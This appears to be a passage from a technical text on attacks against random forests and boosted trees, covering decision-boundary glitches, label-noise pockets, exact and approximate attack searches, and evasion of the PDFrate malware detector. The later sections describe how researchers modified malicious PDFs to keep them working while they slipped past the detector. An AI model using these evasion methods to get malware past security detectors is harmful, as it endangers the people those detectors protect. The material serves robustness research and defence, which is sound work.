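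Chandra and colleagues measure a glitch by the smaller of its two jumps, divided by the width of the range. If a model's output can never change faster than L per unit of input, no glitch can be larger than L/2. A tree ensemble has no such limit, because its output jumps at every threshold. The researchers' search program found glitches in almost every published model they examined. Random noise will rarely move an input into such a narrow range, but an attacker who finds the range can move an input there deliberately.

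These models were boosted trees, which add up scores of different sizes, so a few influential trees can cause a glitch. In a random forest, each tree has one vote, so a glitch requires several trees with thresholds close together. Glitches may therefore be less common in forests, but the design does not prevent them.

### Confident answers where there are no data

A tree assigns a class to every possible input. The bearing tree described earlier classifies any vibration above 0.6 as "faulty", so a reading of 40 on a scale from 0 to 1 gets the same answer as a reading of 0.7. This helps when a sensor reads slightly outside its normal range, because the forest still gives a sensible answer.

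Most of the space of possible inputs contains no training data. Suppose a forest uses 20 features, with nine thresholds on each. The thresholds divide the space into 10²⁰ boxes, and 10,000 training examples can occupy at most 10,000 of them. Every leaf of a single tree contains at least one example, but the boxes where leaves from different trees overlap are nearly all empty. The trees can still vote unanimously on an input in an empty box, so a high share of votes is not evidence that any of them was trained on similar inputs.

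Natural inputs rarely fall far from the training data because their features tend to vary together as they did during training, but an attacker can combine values that never occur together.

Chandra and colleagues compared a classifier's weak points with its training data. They took a published boosted-tree model and used an existing tool to search for changes in the model's answer within a small distance of 2,200 test inputs. The tool found 258 such changes.

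| Training inputs within the same distance | Cases |
|---|---|
| Some with different labels | 35 |
| At least two, all with the same label | 137 |
| Fewer than two | 86 |

The nearby data justified a change in the model's answer in only the 35 cases in the first row, or 14 per cent. A third of the cases were in places with almost no data. In more than half, the nearby data agreed but the model's answer changed anyway, so empty regions are only part of the problem. The proportions could differ for a random forest.

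### Pockets around wrong labels

With standard resamples, a forest of fully grown trees usually predicts each training example's given label at that example's exact location, even if the label is wrong. Statisticians say a classifier interpolates if it reproduces every training label.

Wyner and colleagues argue that interpolation helps a forest tolerate noise, because each wrong label then affects only its immediate surroundings. In one simulation, they placed 400 training examples in a square where the right class was the same everywhere, and gave 80 of them the wrong label. A forest of 500 trees classified 94 per cent of the square correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which also interpolates because it copies the label of the closest training example, got 79 per cent right. In a similar test with 20 features and 1,000 wrong labels among 5,000, the forest misclassified only one of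 10,000 random test points.

The result was the same on real recordings of vowels. Flipping 100 of about 3,800 training labels raised the forest's error rate from 9.4 to 10.0 per cent, while the nearest-neighbour classifier's rose from 10.5 to 12.6 per cent.

An attacker can still look for the pockets of wrong answers. Each of the 80 mislabelled examples in the square marks one. If these examples are scattered at random, about nine in ten locations are within 0.1 of one. A random step of length 0.1 ends in a pocket only about 6 per cent of the time, because the pockets cover that share of the square.

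With more features, the mislabelled examples are farther from any given input. When 1,000 are scattered at random over 20 features, the nearest one typically differs from the input by about 0.46 in at least one feature. The attacker may not have to change the input that much, because a pocket in 20 dimensions can be wide and still have a tiny volume.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018), for example, analyses a method that joins the training examples into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and blends the labels at the corners to classify the inputs inside. If one corner is mislabelled, the method is wrong wherever that corner has more than half of the weight. This region is a half-size copy of the whole shape, so in d dimensions it takes up 1/2^d of the volume, which is a quarter for a triangle and less than one part in a million in 20 dimensions.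 In both cases, the region reaches halfway along every edge that leads to the mislabelled corner.

Belkin and colleagues argue that any interpolating classifier must have adversarial examples if the training data contain label noise. If the classifier is nearly optimal on average, its wrong answers become rare as the data set grows, but eventually there is one close to every input. A directed search then easily finds errors that random sampling hardly ever finds. Their theorems concern the triangle method and a form of nearest-neighbour classification, so the argument applies to forests only by analogy.

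### A guarantee that covers some forests

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a result about classifiers that interpolate, meaning that they reproduce every training label. The result makes no assumption about the type of classifier or how it learned, so it covers a standard forest of fully grown trees as long as the forest interpolates when its trees vote. Forests with at least 50 examples per leaf, or with resamples so small that most trees miss any given example, generally don't interpolate.

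To see how the proof works, cover the region that contains the data with N balls of radius ρ/2, where ρ is the largest change the attacker can make. Any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. With enough training data, the balls that contain much of the data will each contain a mislabelled example, and the attacker can then move any input in such a ball to a place where the classifier is wrong. If the region holds a share μ of all inputs and each label is wrong with probability η, the theorem requires

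n ≥ (8N / (μη)) × ln(2N/δ)

training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least μ/4 of all inputs are then open to attack.

For the square, with η = 0.2 and an attacker who can change each of the two features by up to 0.1, 100 L-infinity balls, which are themselves squares, are enough to cover it. The theorem then requires about 40,000 examples for 99 per cent certainty that a quarter of the inputs are vulnerable. This requirement is very conservative, since the rough estimate was that nine in ten inputs are vulnerable with just 400 examples. With 20 features, the number of balls rises to 10²⁰, and the required sample becomes impossibly large.

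Paleka and Sanyal also show that no general theorem can do much better. They construct a case in which the training set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, yet some classifier fits all the noisy labels and resists small changes to nearly every input. So in high dimensions, whether fitting wrong labels makes a classifier easy to attack depends on how the data are distributed and on which of the many possible interpolating classifiers the algorithm produces.

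The danger is greatest where the data are dense. Suppose 20 training examples lie so close together that the attacker can move any of them to the position of any other. With 20 per cent label noise, the probability that at least one has a wrong label is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8 per cent. If a forest fits all the labels, the attacker can almost certainly make it misclassify any input that falls among these examples.

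A poisoner can lower a forest's accuracy with far fewer wrong labels than it would take if the errors were random. But Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips can make an interpolating classifier almost as vulnerable to crafted input as the worst poisoning at the same rate, given somewhat more data and a slightly larger limit on the attacker's changes. Random flips occur throughout the data and leave pockets wherever they occur. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human labelling mistakes did less harm than random flips at the same rate. A likely reason is that people mostly mislabel cases that are hard to classify, so their mistakes cluster.

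### What the averages miss

Many practitioners judge a forest by its out-of-bag error, which estimates its error on new data. The algorithm classifies each training example using only the trees that did not train on it, then calculates the share of wrong answers. Both this error and the correlation between trees in Breiman's bound are averages over ordinary inputs. These averages are the right measure for random errors, but an attacker can look for the rare inputs on which many trees are wrong at once.

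A forest might have 100 trees that are each wrong on about 10 per cent of ordinary inputs, independently of one another. Suppose one input in a thousand is of a rare kind that the same 60 trees always get wrong and the other 40 get right. The forest's error rate is then about 0.1 per cent, and the average correlation between two trees' errors is about 0.003. Both figures are low, but an attacker who can turn an input into the rare kind will fool the forest every time.

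Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, work out when voting does protect against crafted input. Suppose an odd number k of models vote, each model is wrong about at most a share p of the crafted inputs, with p below one half, and the correlation between any two models' errors on those inputs is at most ρ. The majority is then wrong with a probability of at most

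v / (v + k(½ − p)²), where v = p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For 101 trees with p = 0.3, the upper limit on the forest's error rate is 36 per cent when the correlation is 0.1 and 73 per cent when it is 0.5. If the errors are independent, a sharper formula gives a limit of 0.015 per cent, so even a modest correlation removes most of the guarantee. Both p and ρ refer to crafted inputs, so values measured on ordinary data cannot replace them. When an attack targets the vote itself, at least half of the trees are wrong on every input where it succeeds.

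### Sparse trees and diverse sets of trees

Hsu and colleagues also tested how easy individual trees are to fool. For three data sets, one on repeat offending and two on credit, they computed the Rashomon set of small decision trees, which contains every such tree that performs almost as well as the best one. All features had yes-or-no values, and the attacker could change one value in each row. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy.

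This is partly because the training method for sparse trees penalizes each leaf, so splitting a node into two leaves with the same answer is never worthwhile. If the last split before an input's leaf has another leaf on its other side, changing the one value tested there therefore always changes the answer. That single change can be large in practice, such as moving an income from below 50,000 to above it. The result covers only single small trees, so it does not show how a vote among them would perform.

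In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues crafted inputs against the best tree in each of six Rashomon sets and tried them on the other trees. Each set contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees. The more a tree's predictions on ordinary data differed from the attacked tree's, the better it usually did on the crafted inputs. On four of the six data sets, the rank correlation between this difference and accuracy under attack was above 0.7. It was weaker on the other two, where some trees did well on the crafted inputs despite matching the attacked tree's predictions on all the ordinary data.

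Hsu and colleagues propose to use this diversity by keeping many good trees in reserve and switching to a different one after an attack. This requires someone to notice the attack, and the replacement may share some of the weakness. They tested the idea on ten related neural networks that classify animal pictures. Attacks reduced the targeted network's accuracy from 97.3 to 44.0 per cent. The other nine averaged 61.7 per cent on the same crafted pictures, which is better but still a large loss.

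An attacker might also target several trees at once. Hsu and colleagues simulated this with up to ten diverse trees, exhaustively searching for changes that would fool all of them. The more trees the attack had to fool, the less it lowered the accuracy of each. Attacking a random forest is easier, because fooling just over half of the trees is enough.

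## How an attack searches a forest, and how small a change it needs

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output fastest. A forest has no useful gradient, because its output is constant within each box formed by its thresholds.

That rules out one way of searching, but the boxes allow another. An attacker needs to consider only the point in each box that is closest to the original input. To find it, the attacker keeps every feature that already lies within the box's range for that feature and moves every other feature to the nearest end of its range. Suppose a box covers vibrations from 0.6 to 0.8 and temperatures from 0.2 to 0.5. For a bearing with a vibration of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.3, the closest point in the box has a vibration just above 0.6 and the same temperature. The smallest successful attack is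 the shortest such move into any box where the forest gives a wrong answer.

There are finitely many boxes, but often far too many to list, as in the earlier example with 10²⁰. The attacks below differ mainly in how they avoid searching every box.

### Finding the smallest change exactly

Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program. This minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear equations and inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Companies sell general-purpose solvers for these programs, so the attacker only has to describe the forest in the right form. Each leaf holds a number, the forest adds up one number from each tree, and the sign of the total gives the class. For a random forest, the numbers can be +1 and −1, which are votes for the two classes.

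The description uses a variable p for each test in the forest, such as "x₀ < 2". p is 1 if the changed input passes the test and 0 if not. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. Each leaf also has a variable l, which is 1 if the changed input ends up there and 0 otherwise.

Constraints then exclude combinations that no real input could produce. A value below 1 is also below 2, so for tests on the same feature with increasing thresholds, the variables must satisfy p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K. In each tree exactly one leaf variable is 1, and every test on the path to that leaf must have the result that leads there. One more constraint requires the forest to give the wrong answer, so if the original total is negative, the new total must be at least zero.

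The last part of the program is the distance to minimise. The test results determine the box, and the box determines the closest point, so we can write the distance as a weighted sum of the p variables plus a constant. This works for L0, L1 and the square of L2. For L-infinity, we add a variable b, constrain every feature to change by at most b, and minimise b.

### An example with four leaves

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the method with a single tree and the input x₀ = 0, x₁ = 3:

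```
x₀ < 2?  (p₀)
├─ yes: x₀ < 1?  (p₁)
│        ├─ yes: −2  (l₁)
│        └─ no:   1  (l₂)
└─ no:  x₁ < 1?  (p₂)
         ├─ yes:  1  (l₃)
         └─ no:   2  (l₄)
```

The input passes both tests on x₀ and reaches the first leaf, so the output is −2. An attacker wants an output of zero or more. These are the constraints:

```
p₁ ≤ p₀
l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1
l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄)
l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂
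l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄
−2l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0
```

The third line ties the root's test to the leaves on either side of it. The fourth and fifth lines do the same for the lower tests, but with inequalities, because an input that never reaches a node can pass or fail its test without affecting the tree's answer. The last line demands the wrong answer. (The paper gives the value of the third leaf as 1 in one place and −1 in another, but the smallest attack is the same either way.)

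For L0, the quantity to minimise is 1 − p₁ + p₂. The part 1 − p₁ becomes 1 as soon as x₀ is no longer below 1, and p₂ becomes 1 if x₁ drops below 1. For the square of L2, it is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂. Moving x₀ to 1 sets p₁ to 0, which gives 1, and moving it to 2 also sets p₀ to 0, which gives 4. The tree is small enough to check every leaf by hand:

| Leaf reached | Change needed | L0 size | L2 size | Output |
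|---|---|---|---|---|
| l₂ | x₀ from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l₃ | x₀ from 0 to 2, x₁ from 3 to just below 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 1 |
| l₄ | x₀ from 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The smallest change in L2 moves x₀ from 0 to 1. In L0 the second and fourth leaves tie, because L0 measures only how many features change, not how far they move.

A solver avoids this complete listing by temporarily allowing test results to be fractions. The lowest possible L0 objective in the example is then 2/7. No real attack can have a lower objective, and since a real attack changes a whole number of features, it must change at least one. In a large forest, the solver fixes some tests at 0 or 1, computes a lower limit of this kind for the boxes that remain possible, and discards groups of boxes whose limit is worse than the best attack found so far. Once it has explored or discarded every box, it has proved that no smaller change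 exists.

When trees share variables, a big forest can be much simpler to attack than you would expect from its number of trees. In the earlier forest of 101 trees, 21 trees depend on only three thresholds, so three variables describe everything an attacker can do.

The same format can exclude inputs that make no sense. Suppose a table records a bearing's manufacturer in K yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". If pᵢ is 1 when column i is "no" and 0 when it is "yes", the attack must satisfy p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1. Without this constraint, the solver might return a bearing with two manufacturers.

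### Hard in general, feasible on trained forests

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive total is NP-complete, even with no limit on how far that input is from the original. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

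The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. An instance is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning "true", and each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. Only one combination makes the clause false (A false, B true and C false in the example), and the leaf for that combination gets the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. All other leaves get +1.

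The total is m if every clause is true, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause is false. An input with a positive total is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so an attack algorithm that always worked fast would solve 3-SAT fast.

In a random forest with equal votes, no leaf can count for −m, but the proof needs only a small change. Each leaf votes +1 or −1, and we add m − 1 trees that always vote −1. With 13 clauses and 12 such trees, the positive side wins 13 to 12 only if all 13 clauses are true. If one clause is false, the positive side loses 12 to 13.

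These forests are built to encode a logic puzzle, unlike trained forests. For the forest of 80 trees that distinguishes 2s from 6s, a commercial solver found the smallest change needed to each of the 100 test images, in all four measures. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* reports average times of 0.01 to 72 seconds per input on other forests for L-infinity. Boosted trees often took much longer. On a large set of simulated particle collisions, the exact search took 21 seconds for a random forest and 52 minutes for boosted trees, although each model had 300 trees with at most eight levels. For a boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained on crafted inputs, the solver had not finished after a day.

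Attacking thousands of inputs remains slow. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) ran the exact method on random forests for ten data sets, and on six of them it reached a six-hour limit with well over half of the inputs left. Attacks against different inputs tend to change the same features, so a few successful attacks give a good idea of which features to search for the rest. The proposed speed-up relies on this. Restricting the search to 11 per cent of the features cut the time on MNIST digits from 2.7 hours to 16 minutes but missed 8.7 per cent of the possible attacks. Running the full search whenever the restricted one failed raised the time to 27 minutes. On forest cover types, searching 5.6 per cent of the features cut the time from 5.6 hours to 13 minutes and missed 10.7 per cent of attacks.

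### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues also give a fast approximate attack for L0. At each step it tries every value of every feature and makes the single change that moves the total furthest towards the wrong class. It stops when the forest's answer changes. Against the 101 trees it would need three steps, one for each threshold that matters.

Testing every possible change by running the whole forest would be slow, as there can be one candidate for each node in the forest. The attack instead walks through each tree once and keeps track of what the input would have to be to reach each node. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would take changes to two features. In the four-leaf tree, starting from x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 3, it records two results:

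- x₀ from 1 up to 2: the output rises by 3
- x₀ at 2 or more: the output rises by 4

The attack never reaches the third leaf, which requires changes to both features. After doing the same for every tree, it adds up the records for the same feature whose ranges overlap, and picks the best total. Here it would choose an x₀ of 2 or more, although 1 would have been enough, because L0 counts only how many features change, not how much each one changes.

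The method can miss the smallest attack. If a group of trees changes its vote only when vibration and temperature rise together, changing either one alone brings no gain, so the method can overlook the combination. The size of the change it finds is therefore an upper limit on the smallest change needed. But the method is fast, and Kantchelian and colleagues used it to generate more than 11 million crafted inputs for adversarial boosting, which trains boosted trees on attacks against themselves.

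### Changing one leaf at a time

The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* starts from an input that the forest already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original input in small steps, as long as the answer stays wrong.

The misclassified input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the regions covered by these leaves overlap in a single box. At each step, the attack replaces one tree's leaf with another leaf of the same tree that still overlaps the current leaves of the other trees. Of the replacements that keep the answer wrong, it takes the one whose box is closest to the original input. It stops when no replacement gives a closer box. It repeats the search from 20 random starting points so that the result depends less on any one of them.

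The attack can ignore most trees at each step. The current point can't move closer to the original without crossing the edge of some leaf, so only the trees with a leaf edge at that point matter. On boosted trees that classify the ten digits, the attack considered about 370 replacements per step on average and finished in about 160 steps.

Replacing leaves works better than moving one feature at a time across the nearest threshold, because several features may have to change before a tree switches leaves. On the same boosted trees, a search by single features got stuck at an average L2 change of 0.229, while the search by leaves got it down to 0.108.

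The table shows average L-infinity changes and times per input for ordinary random forests, with all features on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Forest's accuracy | Exact search | Search by leaves | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 96.3% | 0.121 (0.34 s) | 0.130 (0.04 s) | 0.135 (1.9 s) |
| All ten digits | 90.7% | 0.009 (21 s) | 0.010 (0.06 s) | 0.017 (2.0 s) |
| Pictures of clothing | 82.3% | 0.032 (34 s) | 0.036 (0.08 s) | 0.036 (2.6 s) |
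| Forest cover types | 74.5% | 0.048 (72 s) | 0.048 (0.04 s) | 0.050 (0.7 s) |
| Particle collisions | 70.2% | 0.006 (21 s) | 0.007 (0.01 s) | 0.008 (0.4 s) |
| Breast cancer | 97.4% | 0.332 (0.008 s) | 0.340 (0.001 s) | 0.797 (0.2 s) |

The search by leaves finds changes within about 17 per cent of the smallest possible on all six data sets, and on forest cover types it is almost 2,000 times faster than the exact search. For the ten digits, an average change of 0.009 is about two of the 256 grey levels in the original images.

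The random search in the last column moves a few randomly chosen features at a time as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change only if the vote margin falls. Unlike random noise, it therefore accumulates harmful changes. On four of the six data sets, it comes within about a third of the optimum using only the scores the trees return.

### Smoothed copies of the trees

An attacker can also give the forest a gradient. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace every test with a gradual transition. Instead of sending an input down one branch, a node sends it down both with weights that add up to 1. The weight of the branch for values above the threshold v is

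1 / (1 + e^(−(x − v)/(τσ))),

where x is the input's value, σ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The output of a tree is then the average of all its leaves, each weighted by the product of the weights along its path.

If the threshold is 0.60, the reading is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a temperature of τ = 0.1 gives the upper branch a weight of 38 per cent. A small increase in the reading raises that weight, so the attacker can follow the gradient towards the threshold. With τ = 0.01, the weight is below 1 per cent and the copy is almost as flat as the real tree. If the temperature is too high, the copy no longer resembles the forest, and attacks on the copy fail against the original. In three tests, the best values of τ were between 0.026 and 0.105.

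Even the smoothed copy has long flat stretches, so the attack adds a little random noise to one feature at a time to keep the search moving. To save time, it can also follow one randomly chosen path in each tree instead of every path, which made little difference to the results. Castiglione and colleagues compared the attack with a genetic algorithm that uses only the forest's scores. The two did similar damage to random forests, but the genetic algorithm took over 400 times as long on German credit records, so access to the trees mainly made the attack faster.

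### Attacks without access to the trees

Some attacks try to estimate a gradient from outside the model by making small changes to each feature and observing the scores. This can fail completely on trees, because a small change rarely leaves the box within which the scores are constant, so the estimated gradient is zero. A tester may mistake this failure for robustness. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) report that a forest trained on network traffic had 81 per cent accuracy under such an attack and 18 per cent under a random search, averaged over a range of attack sizes.

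Other attacks need only the forest's decision. They start from a misclassified input and repeatedly halve the distance to the original until they find the boundary between right and wrong answers. They then try small random changes around that point to find which way the boundary faces, move along it towards the original, and repeat. A forest's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at right angles, so reaching a closer point may require first moving further away, and the attack gets stuck. On boosted trees for the ten digits, two such attacks found average L-infinity changes of 0.117 and 0.195, about eight and fourteen times the true minimum of 0.014. A tester who relied on them would greatly overestimate the model's robustness. These attacks can still succeed often, as the earlier decision-only attack on a cover-type forest did.

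In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, crafts inputs to fool it, and sends them to the target forest, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. This requires no search of the forest itself. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) measured this on LCLD, a set of consumer loan records, where the forest's accuracy without an attack was 64.6 per cent.

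| Model the attack was built on | Forest's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| VIME (neural network) | 6.5% |
| RLN (neural network) | 7.8% |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 21.3% |
| Random forest | 27.5% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 28.1% |
| STG (neural network) | 55.4% |

Attacks built on three of the neural networks did more harm to the forest than attacks built on a forest. A likely reason is that a neural network has a gradient, which allows a stronger search, and that models trained on the same table learn to rely on much the same columns. The harm depends heavily on the choice of substitute, however, and attacks built on STG lowered the forest's accuracy by only nine points. In the other direction, inputs crafted against a forest lowered the accuracy of RLN from 68.1 to 40.3 per cent but that of STG only from 66.0 to 63.8.

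### The digit benchmark

The comparison of seven models on handwritten 2s and 6s, described earlier, is still the best-known evidence that tree ensembles are fragile under attack. The models, trained on 11,876 images, were a random forest, boosted trees, two linear classifiers, an ensemble of linear classifiers, a small neural network and a support vector machine.

The linear classifiers misclassified 1.5 per cent of the test images, more than seven times the forest's 0.20 per cent, but fooling them took larger changes than fooling the forest did. The ensemble of linear classifiers had the same error rate as the forest and was also harder to fool. So, at least on this task, a classifier could be as accurate as the forest without being as easy to fool.

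The solver found the smallest possible changes for the linear models and the tree ensembles. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use approximate attacks, and a better attack might have found smaller changes. The conclusion that these two models resist attack better than trees is therefore less certain than the conclusion about the linear models.

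Kantchelian and colleagues show the sizes of the changes only in a chart. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* gives figures for the same task but a different forest, which has 1,000 trees of at most four levels and is 96.3 per cent accurate. The smallest changes averaged 0.121 in L-infinity and 0.194 in L2. An L2 change of 0.194 could be one pixel brightened by about a fifth of the full range. Random noise of the same L2 size, spread over all 784 pixels, would typically change each pixel by 0.007, which is less than two grey levels.

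Neither study tested such noise, so the benchmark can't show how much worse a crafted change is than a random one of the same size. It is also a single task with two classes. Kantchelian and colleagues chose it partly because pixels can vary independently, which is rarely true of the columns in a table. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) argues that attack methods for images don't apply directly to tables, because they ignore what each column means, and that measures of image similarity don't carry over either. An image of a 2 still looks like a 2 after every pixel changes by 0.1, but the same change to every column of a loan application may make it describe a different applicant or an impossible one.

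### Random and crafted changes to the same forests

Castiglione and colleagues attacked random forests of 100 trees, each with at most four levels, and also tested the same forests on random changes within the same limits.

They set the limits by percentiles instead of raw distances because features have very different scales. With a limit of 0.2, a feature at the median can move anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the training values. For normally distributed values, that is about half a standard deviation either way. Every feature can move this far at once. The table gives the forests' accuracy under random changes and under the attack on a smoothed copy that follows all paths.

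| Data set | No change | Limit 0.2: random, crafted | Limit 0.5: random, crafted | Limit 0.8: random, crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.4% | 89.9%, 7.4% | 51.9%, 0.2% | 39.7%, 0.0% |
| German credit | 71.9% | 70.5%, 44.8% | 66.9%, 25.8% | 64.4%, 22.5% |
| Adult income | 77.6% | 43.7%, 7.1% | 32.8%, 0.5% | 29.9%, 0.2% |

The contrast is clearest in the breast-cancer records. At the smallest limit, random changes reduced the forest's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and crafted changes reduced it by 88, though the result for random changes varied a lot across the three repetitions. At the largest limit, random changes also did serious harm, so the contrast is greatest when the permitted changes are moderate.

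The results on the other two data sets need more careful interpretation. On German credit, as in the label-noise tests, the forest does little better than always guessing the larger class, so its apparent tolerance of random changes is weak evidence of robustness. Its fall in accuracy to 44.8 per cent under attack is still a real loss. On the income data, random changes alone cut accuracy by 34 percentage points, so this forest did not tolerate noise of this size. The paper calls its random baseline both a perturbation and a search. If the baseline kept the most harmful of several random tries for each record, a single random change would do less damage than the table suggests.

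Newer comparisons of this kind mostly use data on network attacks, and one of them is a counterexample. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues against a forest of 100 trees that detects hostile traffic, but allowed changes to only 42 of its 82 features. Random changes had practically no effect, and even at the largest limit on the attacker's changes, the forest provably still detected at least 98.8 per cent of the attacks. Zaro suggests that many of the forest's splits may use features the attacker cannot change, but did not check this.

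## Attacks on forests used as security detectors

Random forests often serve as security detectors, which decide whether a file, web page or network connection is malicious. Attackers therefore have a motive to look for inputs that the forest misclassifies. A malware author works under different limits from an attacker who alters an image of a digit. The malware author can make large changes, because nobody looks at the features, but the file must still work as malware.

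### What the attacker has to know

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, divide what an attacker may know about a detector into its features, its training data, and its learning algorithm, including the settings. The features matter most, because an attacker who knows them knows what to change. An attacker without the training data can collect similar files, and one who doesn't know the algorithm can train a substitute model with a different one. Some attackers have little more than the detector's output, which may be plain verdicts or scores.

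They tested these differences on PDFrate, an online service that estimates whether a PDF is malicious. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 trees that uses 202 features, such as file size, number of pages and length of the author's name. Its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious".

The forest does well on ordinary documents. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) ran their own detector, PDFrate, on 100,000 documents from a real network. At a threshold of half the votes, the version trained on 10,000 public files caught all 273 malicious documents and wrongly flagged 243 of the other 99,727, or 0.24 per cent. This was a test of natural variation, since nobody had built the documents specifically to fool PDFrate.

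### Crafted files against PDFrate

Šrndić and Laskov padded malicious files with content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. This let them set 35 of PDFrate's 202 features freely and increase another 33. They used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should be especially hard to disguise. All but three started with a score of 100 per cent.

One of the two attacks on PDFrate, called mimicry, moves a malicious file's features towards those of a benign document. For each file, the attacker tried 30 benign documents and kept the version that best evaded a detector on the attacker's own computer. The other attack followed the gradient of a substitute support vector machine, in the hope that PDFrate would make the same mistakes. The attacker submitted only the finished files to PDFrate, and a separate analysis service confirmed that they were still malicious.

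| What the attacker knew | Median score after the more effective attack |
|---|---|
| Features | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | 37% |
| Features and training data | 29% |
| All three | 28% |

Knowing the algorithm as well as the features didn't help, because the gradient attack can't use a forest and the attacker had to use mimicry instead. In five of the six combinations of attack and knowledge, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50 per cent. The attacker who knew the most still knew only the 135 features that PDFrate's documentation describes, and did only six points better than one who knew just the features.

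The randomness in how a forest grows did not make PDFrate's scores hard to predict either. When Šrndić and Laskov trained their own forest on the same public data as PDFrate, it gave the fully informed attacker's files a median score of 29 per cent, and PDFrate gave them 28. Averaging a thousand trees removes most of the effect of chance on the score. A local forest trained on similar data instead was less accurate, predicting a median of 18 per cent for files whose median PDFrate score was 37.

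These attacks did not minimize their changes to each file. When the attacker knew the training data, the gradient attack changed the same 45 features in almost every file. The result is therefore little help in estimating how close a malicious file lies to the forest's decision boundary, but it shows that an attacker can move a malicious file across that boundary and keep it working.

Šrndić and Laskov describe random forests as robust to noise in data but not designed to resist adversarial noise. They did not measure tolerance of random noise. The closest comparison is with the ordinary documents. PDFrate made very few errors on these files, which differed in many ways but had not been designed to exploit its weaknesses.

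### An attack that uses only scores

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, showed that an attacker can evade a detector using only its scores and a rough idea of the kind of features it uses. Their program makes random edits to a malicious file and submits each edited version to the detector. It opens each version in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does, and discards versions that have lost their malicious behaviour. It then makes further edits to the remaining versions that the detector scored as least malicious.

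A search program started with 500 malicious files and, for every one, found a working version that PDFrate classified as benign. The search took about a week on one desktop computer. For 162 of the files, a single edit was enough. In one example, the score dropped from 0.998 to 0.43 with no change in the malicious behaviour. The hardest 100 files needed between 48 and 354 edits.

The program saved time by trying edits that had worked on earlier files, and 72 sequences of edits were enough for all 500 files. The faster exact searches described earlier showed that attacks on other forests also tend to change the same features. A malware author who finds one successful disguise can therefore reuse it on many files.

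The experiment tested an open-source copy of PDFrate with the 135 documented features, not the online service. The attacker could also submit unlimited versions, and the detector did not change in response. These conditions are realistic for a detector that runs on the attacker's own computer, but the operator of an online service could notice thousands of similar submissions.

Xu and colleagues chose the 500 files from a collection of 10,980 using two filters, neither of which has an obvious connection with how easily a file can fool PDFrate. They excluded most of the others because those files showed no network activity in the sandbox, so the program couldn't have checked whether they still worked. They also needed files that a second detector, Hidost, recognised as malicious, which were only about a third of those left.

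The program also fooled Hidost, a support vector machine designed to resist evasion, with all 500 files. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to both detectors' reliance on features that often accompany malware in the training data but that malware doesn't need in order to work. A forest can tolerate random errors in such features, but an attacker can change many of them together, always in the direction that looks benign.

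### Disagreement among the trees as a warning

Many of the crafted files that get past PDFrate do so by a narrow vote. Smutz and Stavrou therefore proposed a third answer, "uncertain", for files on which the trees disagree. If v is the share of votes for "malicious", they define agreement as

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|.

With two classes, A is the absolute value of the vote margin. A file counts as uncertain when A is below 0.5, meaning that between 25 and 75 per cent of the trees vote "malicious". To pass as benign, a file then needs "benign" votes from three quarters of the trees instead of half.

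They rebuilt Šrndić and Laskov's attacks, using 100 files for each, and submitted the files to PDFrate. The table shows how many files would pass under each rule.

| What the attacker knew | Attack | Pass with a simple majority | Pass with the "uncertain" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Mimicry | 72 | 2 |
| Features | Gradient of a substitute | 99 | 7 |
| Features and algorithm | Mimicry | 85 | 7 |
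| Features and training data | Mimicry | 74 | 10 |
| Features and training data | Gradient of a substitute | 99 | 4 |
| All three | Mimicry | 95 | 33 |

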